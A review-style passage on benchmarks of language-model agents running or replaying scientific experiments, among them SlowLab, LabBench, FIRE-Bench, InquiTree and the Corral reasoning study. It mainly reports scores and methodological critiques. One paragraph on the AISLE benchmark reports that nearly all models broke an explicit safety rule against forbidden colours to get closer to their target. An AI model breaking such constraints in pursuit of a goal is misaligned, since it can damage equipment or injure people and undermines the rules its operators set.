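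SlowLab also includes a statistical baseline, a form of Bayesian optimisation with the same interface and budget. It runs the grower setting in one compartment and a variation on it in another, then searches near the best policy so far. At first it can move each set-point by up to 35% of its range, which is 2.8 °C for the day temperature. It recommends only policies it has tried.

The gap between each model and this baseline has two parts. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, suggested a policy before its experiments that scored 1.0 euro less than the grower setting, where the baseline starts. It then gained 1.3 euros during the year while the baseline gained 4.3, which added another 3.0 to the gap. All figures are in euros per square metre:

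| Method | Score at the start | Final score | Gap due to start | Gap due to search | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 29.34 | 33.62 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 | – | – | – |

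The total gaps are well above 2 euros, the smallest difference Ding and Feng decided in advance to treat as important. After a year of experiments, no model did significantly better or worse than the grower setting. Only DeepSeek improved significantly on its own first suggestion.

The two parts of the gap are probably connected. A poor starting policy leaves more easy improvements to make, and the models that started lowest gained the most. Giving DeepSeek the grower setting, which Ding and Feng suggest as a next test, might therefore close less than the full 4.0 euros.

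Expert advice made a large difference in another farming test. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* uses process models and records from a working research farm to test agents that run a whole season. The agents fell 34% short of the human reference yield without advice from human experts and 7% short with it.

### Campaigns that share a first planting

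Ding and Feng also tested whether measurements taken while crops grow lead to better recommendations. They had each model plant its first crops once, without telling it whether it would get these measurements, and then continued the campaign in two branches. Starting both branches from the same crops made the comparison less noisy than running separate campaigns, in which a language model may plant different crops each time. In one branch the model could read the climate, plant growth, harvest and resource use at any time, while in the other it could read only each compartment's status and the totals for each finished crop.

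| Method | With readings | Totals only |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 | 28.31 |

Every method scored slightly lower with the readings. Chance could explain these differences, but the 95% intervals exclude a benefit of more than half a euro.

The language models had little opportunity to benefit from the readings because of how they scheduled their crops. In 94% to 100% of the branches with readings, depending on the model, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished. By then, the branches with and without readings both had the final totals. Only one campaign stopped a crop early.

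The baseline did use the readings. In the middle of the first season, it planted two more compartments with help from a tool that predicts a growing crop's final margin. On development sites, the tool's error at day 90 was about 5.8 euros, more than the baseline gained in the whole year, so the tool's predictions were probably too rough to distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one.

Ding and Feng count the models' habit of planting in two batches as a weakness, because the models could have planted empty compartments in mid-season. But the rules of SlowLab favour batches:

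| Plan for one compartment | Finished crops | Evidence available at the last planting |
|---|---|---|
| Plant on day 0 and again on day 182 | 2 | Final results of the first crops |
| Leave empty and plant on day 90 | 1 | 90 days of readings |
| Plant on day 0, destroy the crop on day 60 and replant | 1 | 60 days of readings |

A crop planted on day 90 occupies its compartment until day 270, long after the last planting date, so its result can affect the final recommendation but not any later experiment. Destroying a bad crop has the same drawback, and it saves nothing because losses during the campaign don't affect the score. Filling all four compartments on day 0 and again on day 182 gives more results and better evidence for the second planting. In DeepSeek's example, leaving compartments empty was a bigger mistake than planting in batches. A two-year campaign would test scheduling better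 because the results of mid-season crops could guide later ones.

An agent also can't use readings to improve the crop they come from, because that crop's set-points are fixed. In a real greenhouse, set-points can change while the crop grows. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports on five teams that each ran a greenhouse compartment for six months and used sensor data to adjust its set-points. All five did better than experienced growers. Their systems combined expert rules with prediction and control algorithms, and were not language-model agents. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) uses the same greenhouse model as SlowLab to test this kind of continuous control.

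Staggered experiments would also require an agent to handle results that arrive while it is doing something else. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 tasks, many of them software or office work, in which a main agent delegates parts of the job to other agents. Nine agents, including ones built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded 26.0% of the time on average when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when they arrived together. All nine did worse with separate arrivals, so staggering experiments might lower an agent's performance even where it makes better use of the available time.

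### Swapping the reader

A poor recommendation can come from uninformative experiments or from a wrong conclusion drawn from informative ones. To separate these causes, Ding and Feng took the final evidence from 64 campaigns, 16 for each of the three models and the baseline. They removed the name of the method that had collected each set of evidence, then asked all four methods to recommend a policy from it. For example, if a model's own recommendation scored 27 euros and the baseline's recommendation from the same evidence scored 29, replacing the model's recommendation with the baseline's gained 2 euros.

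| Method reading the evidence | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | +0.85 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | −0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.57 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.64 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. When the baseline used evidence from the language models, it gained at most 1.67 euros on average for any one model, well short of the gaps of 4.0 to 5.6 euros. Ding and Feng conclude that the main problem probably lies earlier, in where the models start and which policies they try.

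However, the baseline can recommend only policies that someone has already tried. In DeepSeek's example campaign, it would have had three to choose from. A reader who knew more about greenhouses might use the same evidence to suggest a better policy that nobody had tried. The swap also can't show which method collected the best evidence, because the methods collected it at different sites.

### What the baseline knew

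The comparison between the models and the baseline was unequal. Besides the grower setting, the baseline had a statistical model that Ding and Feng had fitted to 788 crops from development sites. This model separates a policy's effect from the season's, which DeepSeek failed to do in the example.

Without this knowledge, Bayesian optimisation did badly. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain version that fitted its statistical model only to the few crops in each campaign scored 7.30 euros below the grower setting. On development data, models fitted this way had an average error of 19.7 euros, compared with 18.3 euros for predicting the mean of the crops so far. The model fitted to the 788 earlier crops had an error of 11.3 euros.

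Ding and Feng replaced the plain version before the main study, so it never ran on the 48 test sites. On those sites, the language models ended between 1.32 euros below and 0.28 euros above the grower setting. The sites differ, but this suggests the models might have beaten an optimiser that also lacked knowledge of greenhouses.

A programming error also affected the size of the gap. In the original run, the software passed the set-points to the baseline's statistical model in the wrong order, and the baseline scored 31.10. After Ding and Feng corrected the error and reran the affected campaigns, the baseline scored 33.62, and GLM's gap grew from 1.43 euros, which was not significant, to 3.99 euros.

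The corrected baseline could still be improved. On eight of the sites, a long numerical search found policies that beat the grower setting by an average of 7.56 euros, compared with 4.83 euros for the baseline.

### Cheap models and one simulated greenhouse

SlowLab's results come from a single simulator, and some of its assumptions strongly affect the gap. On 16 sites, Ding and Feng raised the rate at which heat passes through the side walls to a value just above the normal range. DeepSeek's gap fell from 5.23 to 2.19 euros, and MiMo went from 3.04 euros behind the baseline to 0.30 euros ahead.

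The simulator also failed a check against data from the real greenhouses of the 2019 challenge. Its typical error was 2.6 °C for temperature (the limit was 2.04 °C) and 10.0 percentage points for humidity (the limit was 8.5), though it passed for carbon dioxide. SlowLab's scores therefore do not predict what a real grower would earn.

The three models are cheap and ran with little or no reasoning. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in its new family. Ding and Feng switched off V4.1 Flash's reasoning mode and limited GLM's reasoning to 1,024 tokens per call. These settings can matter a lot, since V4.1 Flash did much better on Lorup's problems when it could reason for longer.

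Cost is a practical reason for testing such models. All of the language-model calls in SlowLab cost $18.70, whereas a single run with GPT-6 Astra cost $213 on average in another simulation with delayed consequences. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes that simulation, in which agents buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. In some runs, customers who don't get their full orders buy less in the following weeks. GPT-6 Astra made an average profit of $7,749, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost $3,036, so stronger models might do much better in SlowLab too. But only three of the 16 models beat a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412.

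Agents in the wholesale simulation often wrote down a problem and then failed to act on it. Shortages drove customers away in 323 runs. The agents noted this connection in 69 of those runs, but in only 12 of the 69 did they protect all their customers within three days of noting it. GPT-6 Astra once noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Unlike in SlowLab, acting on evidence midway would have helped. When Bansal and colleagues replayed such episodes with orders based on the agents' own notes, the value of the business at the end of the 90 days rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

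## Replaying decisions from real research

Simulators such as SlowLab can make an agent wait for results, but people designed the systems it experiments on. Another kind of test uses research that scientists have already done. The agent gets what the scientists knew at some point, and a judge compares its next step or conclusion with theirs. This costs far less than running a laboratory, but the records contain results only for experiments the scientists ran.

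### LabBench: choosing the next step

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) of Gamow Labs present 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but not the decision or the laboratory's interpretation of the evidence. It must commit to a next step, which Gamow grades against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The test is unrelated to the similarly named *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), a set of 2,457 biology questions from FutureHouse, or its successor, LABBench2, from Edison Scientific.

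Each agent ran once per task, in its developer's harness:

| Model | Criteria passed | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

The agents were better at interpreting evidence than at choosing what to do about it. They passed 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 9% of the 70 criteria about experiment design.

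These design scores rest on few decisions, because the 61 design criteria (out of 406) come from only three tasks of 20 to 22 criteria each. Criteria within a task also tend to be passed or failed together. In one task, Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20 when it reversed its ranking of two experiments. Astra passed 52% of the criteria about a task's core decision, so the agents' choices weren't uniformly bad.

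### What one added sentence changed

Astra reversed that ranking because of a hint. Reilly and colleagues took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added to each task one sentence pointing to evidence the agent already had. Astra then got all five right.

In the task with the reversed ranking, four compounds kill cells, and one of them quickly triggers unusually strong activity in NF-κB, a signalling system inside cells. The records don't show whether this activity causes the deaths or merely accompanies them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

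Another task concerned an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments. All five agents chose the conditions with the longer typical fragment, 238 base pairs against 210, and overlooked a large amount of uncut DNA. Given the hint to consider the whole range of fragment sizes, Astra made the same choice as the laboratory. Its score rose only from 35% to 40%, so correcting one decision doesn't always help an agent meet many more criteria.

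Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. Astra could apply the right idea once a hint named it. But a large part of choosing an experiment is deciding which of many relevant ideas should determine the choice, and the people who wrote the hints did that part already knowing the laboratory's answer. Claude Fable 5.1 improved similarly on EurekaBench when it could see the insight questions.

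Gamow ran each hinted task once and reports no repeat runs without the hint. Chance is still unlikely to explain all five corrections. If rerunning a task without the hint corrected a wrong decision one time in five, all five would be corrected only about 3 times in 10,000. A more serious possibility is that Astra follows whatever consideration the prompt stresses. Adding a sentence that favoured the wrong option would test this.

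The laboratory's own choice may not have been the best one. Nobody ran the experiments that the agents preferred, so no result shows that they were worse. A laboratory may also have chosen for reasons missing from its records, such as which reagents it had in stock. Biologists checked every LabBench task, which should remove the most arbitrary decisions. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, an account by the software company Benchling of building similar tasks, lists separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning as one requirement of such work.

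Gamow also has a commercial interest in the result. It offers to produce such tasks at scale and invites partners, so it benefits if leading models fail at something they might learn from its data.

### FIRE-Bench: rediscovering a published finding

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has agents run their own experiments. Each of the 30 core tasks comes from a published study of how language models behave. The agent receives the research question, the data and the measures to use, but not the study's design or conclusion. In one task, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

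A model judge splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them. The scores are precision, recall and F1, as in SciGym, but for claims instead of reactions and out of 100. These runs took place mainly in August 2025:

| Harness and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
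| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error began: planning, writing code, running the experiment or drawing the conclusion. A language model proposed the stage for each error, and the researchers checked it. Most errors began in planning or in drawing the conclusion.

A study of racial bias in medical predictions illustrates the planning errors. The original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they could not isolate the label's effect. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 both scored zero. The agents' comparison was unsound whether or not the published answer is right.

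The breakdown by stage depends on the choice of studies, all of which needed little computing. On another set of tasks about image models and neural networks, three of the agents averaged below 25. In the tasks that needed more computing, failures shifted towards code and execution.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether valid discoveries are marked down for differing from the original study. They classed only 4.5% to 10.9% of each agent's false claims as plausible alternatives. Of Claude Code's false claims, 65.5% contradicted the published finding. But this check relies on the study being correct, so a sound result that disagreed with it would count as a contradiction.

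### InquiTree: papers as branching paths

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into trees. In each tree, the research question branches into subtopics, each with a study and a result, and some subtopics open only after the agent has explored others. The agent proposes a subtopic in its own words, and a program accepts the closest available one if the wording is similar enough. Otherwise the agent gets a hint, and the fourth hint names the answer. The agent then designs a study, but the environment replaces it with the paper's own study and returns that study's result. After each result, the agent can repeat the study, explore another subtopic or conclude.

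Each of the paper's conclusions gets a score of 1 if the agent recovers it fully, 0.6 if partly, and 0 if not at all. The program multiplies this score by the share of the necessary results that the agent has seen. For example, if a conclusion depends on four results, and the agent saw three of them and partly recovered the conclusion, the final score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Cui tested five models from 2025. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort did best, exploring 35% of subtopics and getting a conclusion score of 0.295. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored 29% and scored 0.218, while Gemini 2.5 Pro explored 26% and scored 0.164. An agent that leaves two-thirds of the tree unexplored will usually score low, however well it reasons about the part it explores. The hints always let agents continue, so their main problem was probably concluding too early.

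Cui also replaced some results with plausible false ones, and counted it as a success if the agent asked to repeat the study. When models had to judge the validity of the false results in isolation, many were right only about half the time. Inside the tree, they could ask to repeat fewer than half of the studies with false results. Cui interprets this as critical judgement eroding during long tasks.

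The two figures aren't comparable, though, because a model that guesses also rejects half of the true results, while agents inside the tree repeated true results far less often than false ones. An agent that repeated 30% of false results and 2% of true ones would distinguish them much better than a guesser, although 30% looks worse than 50%.

Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff, which may mean that the models had memorized some of the older ones. FIRE-Bench found no consistent difference. Both comparisons have few papers on each side of the cutoff, and the newer papers may be harder.

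### Where replay and live experiments part

The tests differ most when an agent has an idea that the original scientists did not try:

| Setting | What happens to the agent's own experiment |
|---|---|
| LabBench | Nobody runs it, and the marking compares it with the laboratory's choice |
| InquiTree | The agent gets a hint or the result of a similar study from the paper |
| FIRE-Bench | The agent runs it, but the marking compares its conclusion with the published one |
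| Live laboratory | Its own result comes back |

A live experiment can therefore show that an agent's unusual choice was right, or that the scientists' was.

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and a team of chemists the same problem at the University of Liverpool. A robot mixed formulations that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and measured the output. The search covered the amounts of 25 possible ingredients. GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 formulations. From there, the model and the chemists separately chose ten more batches, or 160 experiments each.

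*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chemists tried more varied formulations than the model and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate model runs. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, while the model spent about one hour and its experiments ran at twice the rate.

Yeow and colleagues also restarted the model 20 times from the point where the two campaigns split, which produced 320 proposals. Of these, 194 used the same four ingredients: a light-absorbing material called nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and the detergent SDS. The chemists' best catalyst used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2, a combination that appeared in only two proposals. The chemists included this combination in their first hypothesis because SDS had helped nanoCOF2, so they tried SDS with the three related materials.

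The campaign also ran into problems that a cleaned-up record would probably leave out. In the first 20 batches, the best formulations produced more hydrogen than the detector could measure. The researchers could see this in the raw signal, where a peak had split in two, but the model received only the peak areas. They cut the illumination time from 60 to 15 minutes to bring the readings back into range. The model also often treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of its mass. A dose counted as 15% platinum would be about 6%. The robot would still return a normal reading, so only someone who checked the model's reasoning would notice the error.

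The comparison covers one model, one team and one reaction. The chemists also had some advantages, such as seeing physical changes in the mixtures that the model was never told about. Large batches may also have held the model back. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that language models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time.

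Möller and colleagues instead have their agent set up and supervise a campaign, while Bayesian optimisation does most of the routine searching. One campaign raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in five days and 23 experiments. In another, the agent noticed and corrected a measurement failure partway through.

### Protein designs that met a real test

Whether a protein binds to its target doesn't depend on an earlier scientist's decisions. According to *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 designs, and 17 (8%) met the binding target. Anthropic cautioned that a protein that binds is still far from a working antitoxin. The laboratory tested fewer than one design in a thousand, so the 8% success rate depends heavily on the filter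 and doesn't show how many of the other designs would have met the target.

A separate campaign had a higher success rate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described Claude's work on minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets and that 22% to 35% of its designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Adaptyv Bio, one of two outside companies that tested the designs, did not know which Claude version had made which protein. The targets came from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions and benchmarks, so they may have been easier than the antitoxin problem. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that Claude got better or worse.

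### Why a laboratory is unlike a proof checker

A program that checks a mathematical proof is fast, costs little to run, and returns the same result every time. By contrast, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues describe the feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy.

Slow experiments limit how often an agent can revise its ideas. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that testing 1,260 of the August designs took almost three weeks. Running many tests at once doesn't remove this limit. Scientific American reports that in a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo, a system driven by GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and made a protein about 40% more cheaply than an earlier benchmark. But Möller and colleagues count six rounds of experiments, so GPT-5 had only five chances to use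 one round's results in the next. Some physical experiments are much faster. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that ran 151 experiments on a magnetic resonance instrument in 20.8 hours, about one every eight minutes.

Because measurements are noisy, a positive result may be false. Suppose 80 of 1,000 designs really bind, and a test detects 95% of them but also passes 5% of the others. It will pass 76 binders and 46 non-binders, so more than a third of its positives will be wrong. Testing all 122 again would leave about 72 binders and two non-binders. But repeats use up experiments that could test new candidates. If the Liverpool chemists had tested everything three times, as they did with most samples in their first six batches, their 160 experiments would have covered only 53 formulations. Repeats also help only with random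 errors, so they would not correct an overloaded detector that gives the same wrong reading each time.

A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof, because a proof checker can locate the faulty step, while a poor yield may come from a wrong idea, a bad reagent or a worn pump. The article from 机器之心 describes AISLE, a benchmark with 4,079 real experiments run in two automated laboratories. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models that completed all the laboratory tests, with 41.19 out of 100. When a pipetting machine gradually became inaccurate, the models adjusted later doses to compensate but rarely suggested calibrating it.

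Mistakes in a laboratory can also do damage. In one AISLE task, the organisers told the models to avoid certain colours while mixing liquids to match a target. Nearly all of them produced forbidden colours to get closer to the target, and none fully passed the safety tests. This was harmless with coloured liquids, but breaking a similar rule with reactive chemicals could destroy equipment or injure someone.

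## How agents reason across 25,000 runs: the Corral study

An agent that tested its idea and one that guessed can submit the same right answer, and most tests would give them the same score. Corral, a test framework that Martiño Ríos-García, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues released in April 2026, evaluates the record of a run as well as its result. The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Each model worked in two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In the other, it calls tools directly and doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

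### From fixed workflows to open inquiry

Some of the domains are workflows with a known series of steps. To model a molecule on a surface, for example, an agent fetches a crystal structure, cuts a surface from it and places the molecule. Other domains require the agent to form and test its own hypotheses, for example to identify the unknown positive ions in a solution. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between.

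In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, measure acidity, filter out solids and hold a drop of the solution in a flame to see what colour the flame turns. A simulator calculates the results from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, so wasted tests can leave too little for useful ones. The agent scores 1 for the right list of ions and 0 otherwise. The easiest level has three to five candidate ions that react very differently. The hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike, so the agent has to design experiments that tell them apart.

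The table gives success rates with ReAct first and direct tool calls second:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling a molecule on a surface | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Planning a synthesis, easiest level | 85% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 5% / 78% |
| Identifying ions, easiest level | 60% / 56% | 6% / 6% | 16% / 16% |
| Identifying ions, hardest level | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |

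### Turning a run into a graph

The team labelled the steps of about 620 ReAct runs and linked them in a graph. A hypothesis is a claim the agent could still revise, and a test is an action that seeks information. Evidence is what the test returns, and a judgement is the agent's interpretation of that evidence. An update replaces one hypothesis with another. A commitment is an answer the agent settles on without full support.

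Here is an invented run on a sample that contains lead:

| Step | What happens | Label | Link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds hydrochloric acid | Test | None |
| 2 | A white solid forms | Evidence | Result of step 1 |
| 3 | The agent proposes that the ion is silver | Hypothesis | Informed by step 2 |
| 4 | It adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride | Test | Tests step 3 |
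| 5 | The solid doesn't dissolve | Evidence | Result of step 4 |
| 6 | The agent concludes that the solid isn't silver chloride | Judgement | Informed by step 5, contradicts step 3 |
| 7 | It proposes lead | Hypothesis | Updates step 3 |
| 8 | It adds iodide to a fresh portion of the sample | Test | Tests step 7 |
| 9 | A bright yellow solid forms, as expected for lead | Evidence | Result of step 8 |

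A program then searches the graph for patterns. Steps 5 to 7 form one of these, a revision after refutation. If the agent had stopped after step 5 and submitted silver, the program would have found evidence with no link leading from it, which counts as evidence not taken up. If the agent had reached step 6 and still submitted silver, the pattern would have been a contradiction without repair.

### How often agents used their evidence

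The overall rates look bad for all three models. The figures for single models are averages over the domains:

| Pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief updated in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

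A passage in the study's appendix gives much lower rates of revision after refutation, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. These figures contradict the table the passage refers to.

In one failed run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester. In another, it obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, but then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

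The rates are harder to interpret than these examples. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that makes 15 observations and has a 7% chance of overlooking each one will overlook at least one in 66% of its runs, even though it uses 93% of what it sees. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to overlook something, which may help explain why Claude, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the worst rate in the first row.

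The 26% is also a share of all labelled runs, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. An agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise, and one that follows a fixed workflow may never need a hypothesis. Unrepaired contradictions appeared in 23% of Claude's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's, an average of about 18%. If revisions were more common than unrepaired contradictions, agents may have changed their minds in more than half of the runs where the evidence required it. Krishnan told Science News that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" despite clear evidence, which is true of some runs but too strong as a general description.

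The low rate of independent tests is more worrying for the open tasks, because a single test can mislead. In the ion example, the white solid alone would have been consistent with silver or lead. But the team did not label scientists' records of the same tasks, so the study doesn't show how often a chemist would run a second test.

### How far to trust the labels

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also labelled the runs. Three experts checked 25 of the labelled runs and agreed with it on 95.7% of items, while they agreed with one another on 92.6%. They mostly judged whether the labels and links Claude had produced were correct, so the check did little to detect links it had missed, and a missing link is what makes evidence count as ignored.

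Several rules make missing links more likely. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. It read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. The scheme also has no direct link from evidence to a new test. If an agent sees no reaction and tries another reagent, it has responded to the evidence, but the graph shows this only if the agent first writes down an interpretation. Every tool result, even a list of files, also counts as evidence.

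Separate annotations by human experts still support the general finding. The experts reviewed 773 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o and marked 1,465 steps at which an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, almost two per run. They marked 973 steps with wrong reasoning, but also 1,433 attempts to check a result.

### The chance of succeeding every time

The usual success rate doesn't measure whether an agent can repeat a success, so the team also calculated the chance that all of k runs on the same task succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 15 runs. There are 1,365 ways to pick four of the 15, and 126 contain only successes, so the chance that four runs picked at random all succeed is 126/1,365, or 9%. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 99%. A researcher who can easily check answers could run this agent four times and keep the answer that works,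 but a researcher who can't has to rely on a single run, which fails 40% of the time.

In the open domains, the chance of four successes in a row was below 10%. Some of this decline follows from the choice of tasks. The team chose from tasks that agents had solved in 20% to 80% of earlier runs, which excluded tasks that an agent always or never solves. Scores on those tasks would stay the same however many successes in a row were required.

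### Giving agents part of a successful run

The same experiment tested whether a good start would help. The harness replayed part of an earlier successful run, repeating each tool call in the live environment, and a new agent continued from there. The agent received either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two.

In the workflow domains, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In spectrum reading, ion identification and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. The team takes this as a sign that the problem lies in the base model, since seeing part of a successful agent's reasoning did not help a new agent.

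The early steps may not help much. An agent identifying ions often begins by looking up the reagents and candidate ions, and it would do the same in a run that later fails. The last steps may nearly give away the answer. In the abstract, the team reports that poor reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the results of this experiment are success rates, which rose sharply when agents received that much of a run.

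The harness also replayed parts of failed runs. When agents took over one or two steps before the end of these runs, their success rate in spectrum reading and ion identification fell to 12% or less. It stayed at 40% or more in a workflow domain, where the task was to train a program to predict material properties. The team concludes that agents that inherit faulty reasoning become anchored to it. In the ion task, another possible cause is that the replayed tests use up some of the limited sample, so an agent that takes over near the end may see the mistake but have too little solution left to correct it.

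### Question scores as predictors of success

Corral also produced evidence in favour of exams. The team wrote 592 multiple-choice questions about the eight domains, 417 on knowledge and 175 on reasoning. A knowledge question might ask which oxide is white and insoluble in water. A reasoning question might describe how an unknown salt behaved in several tests and ask what the results imply.

To turn the answers into measures of ability, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the test-takers' abilities and the properties of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of a right answer is

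P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, which expresses how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If the first question had a discrimination of 3, the same model would have a 95% chance, and a model of ability −1 only a 5% chance. A right answer to such a question therefore counts for more than a right answer to one that weak models often get right too.

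The team gave each model a score for knowledge ability and a score for reasoning ability in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success in the environments from these scores, the domain and its difficulty level, the individual task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Higher reasoning scores were associated with more success in all 16 combinations of domain and difficulty level.

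In the abstract, the team attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the harness. Explained variance is the differences in success that the statistical model accounts for. The 41.4% covers reasoning ability alone, and including knowledge raises it to 45.2%. The domain and level account for another 32.5% and the individual task for 20.7%.

This is weaker support for exams than it sounds, because the study tested only three AI models. The best-fitting version of the statistical model has a separate baseline, effect of knowledge and effect of reasoning for each domain and level. Three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three success rates, regardless of the question scores. The team's method limits how far these numbers can vary, but the 41.4% still partly reflects how much the three AI models differ rather than how well the questions predicted those differences.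 The simplest version is a stricter test because it uses a single effect of each ability for all domains, and in that version the two abilities still account for 31%.

The raw scores show where the questions helped. Each cell gives the score on reasoning questions, then the success rate at the easiest level with direct tool calls:

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
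| Inferring a hidden circuit | 70% → 73% | 40% → 0% | 45% → 47% |
| Identifying ions | 70% → 56% | 30% → 6% | 60% → 16% |
| Reading spectra | 31% → 25% | 14% → 6% | 31% → 6% |
| Simulating molecules | 95% → 80% | 95% → 13% | 95% → 60% |

For circuits and ions, question scores ranked the models in the same order as their success rates. For spectra, Claude and GPT-OSS tied on the questions, but Claude succeeded four times as often. For molecular simulation, all three models scored 95% on the questions, so the scores could not be used to predict that GPT-4o would nearly always fail. Question scores can predict which models will succeed only when the scores differ, and scores that predict success well for these three models may not do so for a fourth.

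### Whether the harness matters so little

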